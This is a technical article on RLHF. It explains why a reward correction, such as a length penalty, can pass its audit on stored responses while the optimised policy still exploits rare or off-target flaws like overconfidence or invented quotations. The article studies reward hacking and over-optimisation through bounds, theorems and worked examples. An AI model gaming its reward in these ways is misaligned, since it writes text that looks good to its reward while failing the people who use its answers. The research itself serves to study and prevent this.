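# Why a reward correction can pass its audit and still be exploited by the optimised policy

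## Proxy rewards, reward corrections and the two distributions involved

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, as with a helpful explanation or a fair summary. They collect comparisons between answers, fit a second model that predicts those comparisons, and train the language model to score highly on the second model. The *true reward* is the quantity people want an answer to score well on, and usually nobody can measure it directly. Training instead raises the second model's score, which is the *proxy reward*. The two agree often enough for the method to work, but they disagree in some well-known ways. The standard example is a proxy that gives longer answers higher scores because of their length. Developers who find such a flaw change the proxy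 and usually check the change on a fixed collection of answers, but training then produces a model that writes different answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because of this difference, a correction can pass its check and still leave the trained model worse.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI established much of the present method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers read a post and two summaries and picked the better one. The team then used these choices to train a *reward model*, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and a response.

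The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $\tilde R$ for the reward model's score. The predicted probability that a person picks $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\tilde R(x,y_1) - \tilde R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being picked by the labeller. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(\tilde R(x,y_w) - \tilde R(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller picked and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. This raises the score of the picked response relative to the rejected one.

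Only differences between scores enter the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that scores can therefore be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt without changing the predictions. The loss also contains no term for kinds of response that the labellers never saw, so the scores for those depend on patterns the network learned elsewhere. The labels are also only a rough measure of quality. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons.

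### What optimisation does with the score

A *policy*, in this setting, is a language model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\tilde R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

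averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected proxy reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over responses the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the reference policy did. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ permits harder optimisation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that he keeps up to date, describes this penalty as the usual choice in RLHF as of 2026.

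The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\tilde R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

We get $\pi^{*}$ by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(\tilde R/\beta)$, then dividing by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. To prove that $\pi^{*}$ maximises the objective, we substitute it into the definition of the KL divergence, which turns the objective for any policy $\pi$ into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^{*}$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

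Because the score is in an exponent, a small lead in score can greatly increase a response's probability. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response once in 10,000 attempts, and its proxy score is one point above all the others, which tie. At $\beta = 1$, its odds grow by a factor of 2.7 and it stays rare. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, and the response makes up about 69% of what the optimal policy writes. The formula doesn't include the true reward, so the response's probability rises just as much if the extra point is the reward model's mistake.

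Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model gives every possible response some probability above zero. The penalty therefore discourages strange responses but does not rule any of them out. Multiplying every score by a constant $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, so a correction that stretches or shrinks the scale of the scores changes how hard the training optimises, even if it leaves every ranking unchanged.

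In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over all possible texts, so developers approach the optimum by sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the 2020 summarisation work, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than expected. A second network, the value function, predicts the expected score, and a clipping rule limits the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper's training), subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. Because the division scales rewards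 differently for each prompt, the exponential formula describes a GRPO run only approximately.

Best-of-N involves no training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats this procedure as a new policy, which is identical to the reference policy at N = 1. As N grows, both the reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy increase. Researchers commonly estimate that divergence as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 for N = 100, although the same paper constructs a case in which the estimate's error has no upper limit. According to Lambert, PPO typically moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N does. The one-in-10,000 response above would make up about 1% of best-of-100 answers, compared with 69% of answers from the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$. Best-of-N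 can therefore put a reward under pressure with little compute, but the pressure is milder than in a full training run.

### Reward hacking, and the length penalty as a correction

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with lower true reward than the base policy had. One example in the paper is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, which is a sensible proxy because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary driving. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins, such as the true reward with its sign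 flipped. Disappointing results do not count as reward hacking unless the true reward falls below the base policy's.

Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" more loosely. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), for instance, treats *length bias* as a form of reward hacking. With length bias, the reward model tends to give longer responses higher scores even when they are no more helpful. A policy that has become twice as wordy and slightly better than its starting point has hacked its reward in this sense but not in Laidlaw's. Laidlaw's strict threshold is too coarse for judging corrections, since a correction can help or harm considerably while true reward stays above the starting level.

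Length illustrates why such flaws are hard to remove cleanly. To limit its influence, Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. Some of the benefit of length was real, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. When the team controlled for length, the rate at which people preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by about five points but stayed near 65%. The effect is larger in more recent training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training increased Qwen3-8B's average response on a chat benchmark from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's length-controlled method achieved equal or greater quality gains with responses of almost the original length, which suggests that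 most of the added text was padding.

A *reward correction* is a change to the proxy reward meant to remove a known flaw; many papers call it a mitigation. The simplest correction for length is a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. Lamparth and colleagues use

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100},$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ counts tokens, so that $\lambda = 4$ costs a response four points for every hundred tokens. Other corrections estimate the bias from data instead of fixing its size by hand. Among those that *CoLD* (2025) lists, one trains separate components for quality and for length, and another estimates from responses of similar length how much of a score length alone accounts for, then subtracts that amount. Length is here the *targeted feature*, the property whose influence the correction is meant to remove. Confidence of tone,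 flattery and heavy formatting are possible *off-target features*: they should not earn reward either, and a length correction does nothing about them directly. In Lamparth's own experiment the penalty shortened the responses as intended, while the policy became overconfident and less accurate.

### Where people check the correction, and where the policy goes

The *audit distribution* is the distribution of prompts and responses used to check a correction. These may come from a public benchmark such as *RewardBench 2* (2025), a held-out share of the human comparisons, or samples from the reference policy. In each case, the responses exist before any policy is trained on the corrected reward. The *policy-induced distribution* is the distribution obtained by drawing a prompt $x$ from the training prompts and then a response from the trained policy $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*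 (2026) makes the same distinction between "off-policy" evaluation, where the evaluator supplies the candidate responses, and "on-policy" evaluation, where the evaluator supplies only the prompt and the model writes the response. It concludes that a fixed collection of responses does not, in general, determine the risk of the model's own behaviour.

Some of the difference between the two distributions arises because benchmark responses often come from other models. But optimisation would create a difference even if the audit used only the reference policy's own samples. By the exponential formula, $\pi^{*}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ only when all responses to a prompt have the same score, so any reward that scores responses to the same prompt differently moves the policy away from the responses on which people checked that reward.

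Ackermann and colleagues analyse how this affects a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses. No reward model of realistic size reproduces human judgement exactly, so fitting one means trading accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. The best fit on the starting model's responses is generally not the best fit on a later policy's responses, and the two are guaranteed to match only before the policy has changed. Collecting more comparisons of the starting model's responses, however many, does not fix this. *DeepSeekMath* reports a related result, in which fine-tuning on fresh samples from the current model did about as well as fine-tuning on the starting model's samples early in training, but clearly better later, when the two models' outputs differed more.

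Lambert separates *overfitting*, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, from *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy score keeps rising on new examples too while the true goal falls behind. Holding back a tenth of the comparisons as a test set guards against overfitting but does little against over-optimisation, because the held-back pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

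The KL penalty limits the drift. Stiennon and colleagues use it to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single sort of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe it as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. But only an infinitely strong penalty would close the gap completely, and then the policy would learn nothing.

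### When a correction transfers

People who report that a correction "works" may mean any of several things. The easiest to check is that it looks right on the audit set, for example that scores there depend less on length while good responses still outrank bad ones. This check only requires scoring stored responses, without any training.

Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average true reward of the responses that a policy $\pi$ writes. A correction *transfers* if a policy trained on the corrected proxy has a higher $J$ than one trained on the original proxy with the same reference policy, prompts and $\beta$. A correction that improves the proxy on stored responses may not transfer. In an experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), researchers trained reward models on the outputs of a weaker model, of a stronger model, or of the policy they meant to improve. All of them got better on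 validation data of the same kind as their training data, but those trained on other models' outputs brought no gain in the final task. The experiment compared whole reward models rather than corrections, but it showed the same gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this the "proxy gap", the discrepancy between a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark and the quality of the policy it produces. A better-chosen audit set narrows the gap. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set predicted improvement far better than accuracy on RewardBench 2 did.

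A correction that transfers for one policy may still fail for another. The reference policy is a factor in the exponential formula, so the same corrected reward produces different optimised policies from different starting models. *RewardBench 2* identifies the match between reward model and policy as something to consider alongside the benchmark score, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that changing only the reference policy can make a successful correction harmful while every audit score stays the same. This matters more to anyone publishing a corrected reward model for general use than to a laboratory correcting its own reward for a single training run, because the publisher needs to know how the correction will work with starting models they have never tried.

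## Theory: how optimisation magnifies errors the audit rarely samples

An audit weights each kind of response by how often it occurs in the audit set, whereas optimisation depends far more on how highly the reward scores it. If a corrected reward scores a very rare kind of response much too highly, the error barely changes the audit result, but the trained policy may end up producing little else.

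### A flaw that occurs once in a million responses

Suppose a developer has corrected a reward for length, and the corrected proxy now scores everything accurately except one kind of response, say answers that end with an invented quotation. This kind has probability $p = 10^{-6}$ under both the audit distribution and the reference policy. All responses have the same true reward, but the proxy overpays the flawed kind by $b$ points. (If flawed answers are in fact worse by $d$ points, the same figures hold for an overpayment of $b + d$, and the policy loses $d$ points of true reward whenever it writes one.)

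An audit of 10,000 responses has about a 1% chance of containing even one flawed answer. An auditor who wanted a 95% chance of seeing one would need about three million responses. The exponential formula for the optimal policy, meanwhile, gives flawed answers the share

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b/\beta}}.$$

The table applies this to three sizes of excess reward. KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The last column shows how many draws per prompt best-of-N would need to produce the same share.

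| $b/\beta$ | Flawed share after optimisation | KL divergence from the reference policy | N for the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 22,000 |
| 14 | 55% | 6.9 | 790,000 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 6.2 million |

The share passes one half when the excess reward $b$ reaches $\beta \log(1/p)$, here $13.8\beta$. Rarity offers little protection because this threshold grows only logarithmically with $1/p$. A flaw a thousand times rarer needs only $6.9\beta$ more excess reward to reach the same share. Lamparth and colleagues set $\beta = 0.02$ in their GRPO experiment, which puts the threshold at about 0.28 points. Their length penalty at $\lambda = 4$ subtracts that much for seven tokens. The conversion is rough for a GRPO run, but an error of this size would be easy to overlook.

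The flaw is easier to exploit in this example because there are no better responses to compete with the flawed ones. Suppose instead that 1% of the reference policy's responses are truly better than the rest by $a$ points. Optimisation raises their probability too, and the flawed responses become more common than them only if $b$ exceeds $a + 9.2\beta$. A strong and accurate signal elsewhere in the reward can therefore protect a policy from a mild flaw.

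The formula also describes the optimum, but real training can only reinforce responses that it samples. A run that draws 100,000 responses from a policy close to the reference policy has about a 10% chance of sampling even one of the flawed kind. The optimiser, like the auditor, may therefore miss an isolated flaw this rare.

Flaws that come in degrees are easier to reach by training. Suppose that confidence of tone follows a bell curve over the reference policy's responses, and that the proxy wrongly adds $w$ points for each standard deviation of extra confidence. Lamparth and colleagues note that, for linear rewards like this one, the optimal policy has the same bell curve, shifted by $w/\beta$ standard deviations. At $w/\beta = 5$, the trained policy's average response is as confident as the top one in 3.5 million from the reference policy. Training can get there gradually, because at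 every stage the slightly more confident samples score slightly higher. The audit set contains almost no responses this confident.

### Best-of-N is a weaker optimiser than training

Lamparth and colleagues advise anyone proposing a correction to test it with best-of-N or with a short PPO or GRPO run, but these tests are not interchangeable for the rare flaw. Best-of-N returns a flawed answer whenever at least one of its N draws is flawed. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* uses to estimate KL divergence. Because this probability is at most $Np$, best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, while training can multiply it by up to $e^{b/\beta}$, which is about 1.2 million at $b/\beta = 14$. Best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 16 times in a million, so a developer who ran it on 1,000 prompts would have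 about a 1.6% chance of seeing one, hardly better than with the original audit.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference policy is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The limit is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses have the same score. Best-of-16 therefore moves at most 1.8 nats from the reference policy. The fully exploited policy in the table moves 13.8 nats, which best-of-N could match only with an N of at least 2.7 million.

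Matching the two procedures by KL divergence doesn't make them equally severe either. At $b/\beta = 10$ the optimised policy has moved only 0.19 nats, much less than best-of-16 can, yet it writes flawed answers more than a thousand times as often as best-of-16 does. KL divergence is an average over everything the policy writes, so it can stay small while one rare kind of response becomes thousands of times more likely.

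A common alternative to both is to sample responses, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds this procedure conservative. If half of all responses pass the filter and flawed ones always pass, one round raises the flawed share from one in a million to two in a million. The increase compounds, so after twenty rounds about half of the responses are flawed. Russo proves that the exact procedure never lowers the success rate when the filter uses the true criterion, but this guarantee can fail when the filter uses a proxy.

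Best-of-N can still do harm at practical values of N if the flaws are common enough. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a public reward model. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. A correction that fails under best-of-N therefore has a serious problem. Passing is weaker evidence, because the test covers only flaws that occur at least about once in N responses.

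### From audit error to error under the policy

The example is an instance of a general rule. Let $e(x,y) = \tilde R'(x,y) - R(x,y)$ be the corrected proxy's error on a response, $\mu_{\text{aud}}$ the audit distribution and $\mu_\pi$ the policy-induced distribution. Write $w = \mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{aud}}$ for the number of times more often the policy produces a response than the audit contains it. An average over the policy's responses equals an average over audit responses weighted by $w$:

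$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{aud}}}[w\,e].$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes. Hence

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{aud}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{aud}}}[e^2]}.$$

The weights average one over the audit distribution, so the average of $w^2$ is one plus their variance. That variance is the *chi-squared divergence* of the policy from the audit, $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{aud}})$. Writing $\varepsilon_{\text{aud}}$ for the root-mean-square audit error, we have

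$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[e]\big| \le \varepsilon_{\text{aud}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{aud}})}.$$

In the rare-flaw example, the error is $b$ with probability $10^{-6}$ and zero otherwise, so $\varepsilon_{\text{aud}} = 0.001b$. The square-root factor is about 21.6, 546 and 998 in the three rows of the table, which gives limits of $0.0216b$, $0.546b$ and $0.998b$. The actual average excess reward is $qb$, which agrees with each limit to within about 0.1%. The bound is so close because optimisation has added probability exactly where the error is, which is the case where Cauchy–Schwarz becomes an equality.

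The magnification is far smaller for best-of-N sampling from the audited reference policy. Mroueh bounds the chi-squared divergence by $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, so with N = 16 the average error is at most 2.9 times the audit error.

No method that chooses responses using only the reference policy and an imperfect proxy can avoid the magnification in general, according to a lower bound from Huang and colleagues. The bound compares such a method with a better policy that one would like to match. Let $C$ be one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. For any $C$ of at least 16 that the setting allows, there is a true reward and a proxy with that error for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, so no such method can guarantee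 a shortfall that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{C}$.

The bound is hard to use as a certificate because it requires the root-mean-square error over the whole audit distribution, and an auditor has only an estimate from a sample. In the example, 99 audits out of 100 would find no error, so the estimated bound would be zero despite the factor of 998. The chi-squared divergence is also infinite if the policy can produce any output that has zero probability under the audit distribution, and then the bound gives no limit.

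### When low error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a reward model's low error on a data distribution ensures a good policy. They measure the trained policy by its *regret*, which is how far its true reward falls short of the best achievable, scaled so that the best policy has regret 0 and the worst has regret 1. They use the term *error-regret mismatch* for cases where a reward model has low error but the policy trained on it has high regret.

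For a permitted error $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, they call a data distribution $D$ *safe* if, for every reward model whose average absolute error under $D$ is at most $\epsilon$ (as a fraction of the true reward's range), every optimal policy has regret below $L$. This definition is demanding because a single reward model within the error limit makes $D$ unsafe if any of its optimal policies has regret of at least $L$. The theorems concern reward models in general, so they also cover corrected rewards. An audit that measures a corrected reward's average error checks whether it is within the error limit.

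The positive result comes first. If $D$ gives every possible response some probability, then for any regret limit there is an error small enough to make $D$ safe (Theorem 3.1). A small enough average error leaves no room for a large mistake on any response, however rare. A companion result shows how small is enough. For a single prompt with a one-step answer, it reduces to

$$\epsilon < \frac{L}{\sqrt{2}}\,\min_{y} D(y),$$

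so the permitted error is proportional to the probability of the *least likely* response. The condition is close to necessary, since Lukas Fluri, in his summary of the paper, says that it is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$. Language makes it hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-500}$. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be under $10^{-501}$ of the reward's range.

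The negative results identify data distributions that are unsafe for a fixed error bound $\epsilon$. A distribution $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and its responses together have probability below $\epsilon$ under $D$ (Proposition 3.3). The proof constructs a reward model that agrees with the true reward everywhere except on that policy's responses, to which it gives the highest possible reward. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward model, but the model's average error is below $\epsilon$ because those responses are so rare in the data.

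More varied data does not always help. Suppose there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies, no two of which ever write the same response. The probabilities of their responses under $D$ cannot add up to more than one, so at least one policy's responses have total probability at most $\epsilon$. This is true for any $D$, so every distribution is unsafe (Corollary 3.4). With $\epsilon$ at 1%, a hundred distinct ways of giving a harmful answer are enough. Fluri suggests that different languages and styles provide them, such as harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space.

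A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the conditions but does not remove the problem. If $D$ covers everything and the error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy is not already the best choice under the true reward with the penalty included (Theorem 4.1). The size of the improvement is unspecified. However, $D$ is unsafe if some deterministic worst-case policy writes responses whose total probability under $D$ is at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$, where the constant $C$ depends on the task, the penalty and $L$ (Theorem 4.2).

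Theorem 6.1 also covers standard RLHF, with a KL penalty and comparisons of the reference policy's own responses. High regret is still possible if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. Fluri and his co-authors expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate nearly all their probability on a tiny fraction of possible texts.

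The rare-flaw example shows why the guarantee fails even with the penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching a share of 99.8% requires an excess reward of 2.0 points for a flaw of probability $10^{-6}$, which adds $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to the average audit error. For a flaw of probability $10^{-9}$, it requires 2.7 points, which adds $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$. As flaws get rarer, the excess reward needed to overcome the penalty grows slowly, while the flaw's contribution to the average audit error shrinks almost in proportion to its probability. For any fixed error threshold, a sufficiently rare flaw can therefore pass the audit and still reach that share.

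These theorems show what could happen under the least favourable reward model. They don't estimate how often training would produce such a model, and Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. But they do prove that a low average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues extend this point from average error to every score computed on audit responses.

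The paper also shows that, for training without a penalty, $D$ is safe if and only if it satisfies a set of linear inequalities (Theorem 3.5). The coefficients depend on the true reward, so a developer could check the inequalities only by already knowing the reward that the reward model is supposed to estimate.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The definition of a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues requires less than low error, only a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the base policy. It deliberately allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows. It still supports a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the policy's gains over the base policy in true and proxy reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes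 does,

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

The derivation of this result standardises both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the proxy gain leaves the least that must come from the true reward.

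Even a very high correlation between the proxy and the true reward can fail to guarantee any improvement in true reward. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of one point over the reference policy's responses. One response in a million is flawed, and these flawed responses are of average quality, but the proxy scores them two points too high. The correlation is then 0.999998. A policy that writes only flawed responses has a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of about a million, so the subtracted term is also 2 and the guaranteed gain is zero. The policy's true gain is also zero, because its responses are only of average quality.

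The bound leads to the training objective of maximising the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the true reward has improved. But $r$ has to be estimated, and an audit that missed the flaw would give a correlation of exactly 1, which makes $\lambda$ zero and removes the penalty.

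Laidlaw and colleagues change the usual RLHF penalty in two ways. They replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, because the KL penalty on a response grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. For the flawed kind of response, the logarithm is 13.8 and the ratio is a million. They also apply the penalty to the states a policy visits, instead of comparing the actions two policies would take in the same state. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in such settings. The two versions of the penalty are the same for a chatbot that writes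 a single reply, but they differ when a model acts over many steps or turns.

The experiments support the point about states more strongly than the one about chi-squared. In the diabetes simulator, the base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands, higher is better), the usual KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, and the chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions gave −47.6. In the RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The result for each penalty uses the strength that worked best, which a developer who could not measure the true reward would have had to guess.

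Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this idea by training policies against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They calculate this worst case in closed form, and in five environments their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with Laidlaw's method. Their derivation also shows that the correlation does not constrain the true reward where the reference policy never goes, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily low.

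### How far staying close to the reference policy helps

Developers can strengthen the KL penalty to try to keep the policy where the audit applies, and there is good evidence that the penalty blocks some kinds of exploitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used an automated search to find token strings that a public reward model scored highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. A policy that wrote it just 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the starting model, and would gain only a few hundredths of a point in average reward. At $\beta = 0.02$, the reward for a string like that would have to be too high by nearly 27 points before the string dominated the policy's output, compared with 0.28 for the one-in-a-million flaw. The penalty therefore works well against gibberish but much less well against fluent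 text that is merely unusual.

Kwa and colleagues also show that the outcome depends on how extreme the errors get. Suppose true reward and error are independent and *light-tailed*, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. If true reward also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise it without limit. For example, if both follow independent bell curves with standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$, optimisation raises average true reward by $\tau^2/\beta$ and average error by $\sigma^2/\beta$. With $\tau = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, 99% of the proxy gain is a gain in true reward, and harder optimisation increases that gain. This case is far more benign than the rare-flaw example, and it may help explain why RLHF with imperfect rewards works as often as it does.

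If the errors are instead *heavy-tailed*, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. They do this by very occasionally writing a response with an enormous error. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring, but they doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. A correction gives a particular reason for doubt, because a length penalty that penalises useful detail makes its largest errors on the responses that most need to be long.

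A chi-squared penalty limits rare responses more tightly than a KL penalty does. Russo compares the largest share of the output that a response of probability $\delta$ can reach under a fixed budget of each divergence. This share shrinks only like $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL, but like $\sqrt\delta$ under chi-squared. With a budget of 1, the one-in-a-million response can reach about 9.5% of the output under KL and 0.1% under chi-squared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue on similar grounds that KL is too weak to prevent over-optimisation. Their alternative, a small change to direct preference optimisation, has a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas theory for standard methods typically requires data that cover every policy training might reach.

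Stricter penalties also hold back rare improvements, because every penalty of this kind limits them in the same way as rare mistakes. An excellent answer that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts is subject to the same 0.1% ceiling as the invented quotation. Developers use reinforcement learning partly to make such answers common, so they have a reason to choose a $\beta$ that also lets rare errors become more common. They could distinguish the improvements from the errors by collecting fresh human labels on the trained policy's own outputs, but this takes time and money.

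The penalty also measures distance from the reference policy, while the bound on error depends on distance from the audit distribution. These distances are the same only if the audit uses the reference policy's responses to the training prompts. Suppose the audit set comes from other models, which produce the invented quotation once in a million responses, while the reference policy produces it once in a thousand. An audit of 10,000 responses still has only a 1% chance of containing one. But a reward that overrates the flaw by about $7\beta$ is now enough to make it appear in half of the trained policy's responses.

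## Theory: why a correction passes the audit it was fitted to

An audit can miss a rare flaw because it contains too few responses. A larger audit would help with that, but not with another problem, which comes from how developers usually fit a correction. They use the audit set to estimate how much the proxy rewards length, subtract that amount, and then check whether the proxy still rewards length on the same kind of data, where the subtraction guarantees a good result.

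### The correction as a regression

Describe each response by $K$ measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence of tone and amount of formatting, and collect them in a column vector $\Phi$. Lamparth and colleagues define the proxy's *linear reliance* on these features as the coefficients of its best linear approximation under the audit distribution:

$$g(\tilde R;\mu_{\text{aud}}) = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{aud}}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{aud}}}[\Phi\,\tilde R].$$

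This is ordinary least-squares regression of the score on the features, applied to the whole distribution instead of a sample. The inverse exists if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Roughly, the coefficient $g_i$ is the number of points the proxy adds per extra unit of feature $i$ when the other features stay the same.

The *projection correction* for feature $i$ subtracts the feature times its coefficient under the audit distribution:

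$$\tilde R' = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i.$$

If the coefficient on length is 0.8 points per hundred tokens, a 300-token response loses 2.4 points. The formula resembles the fixed length penalty, except that the size of the deduction is estimated from the data. Lamparth and colleagues use this formula as a simplified model of several published methods, which estimate a bias with linear probes, fitted curves or separate parts of the reward model.

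Their lemma says that, under the audit distribution, the corrected proxy has a coefficient of exactly zero on feature $i$ and unchanged coefficients on all the others. To prove it, note that regression coefficients are linear in the quantity on the left-hand side, so

$$g(\tilde R') = g(\tilde R) - g_i(\tilde R)\,g(\phi_i),$$

where $g(\phi_i)$ holds the coefficients from regressing feature $i$ on the full set of features. Feature $i$ is its own best approximation, so this vector has a one in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. (In matrix terms, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\phi_i]$ is the $i$-th column of $\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]$, and the inverse turns it into that unit vector.) The subtraction therefore leaves $g_i - g_i = 0$ in position $i$ and changes nothing else.

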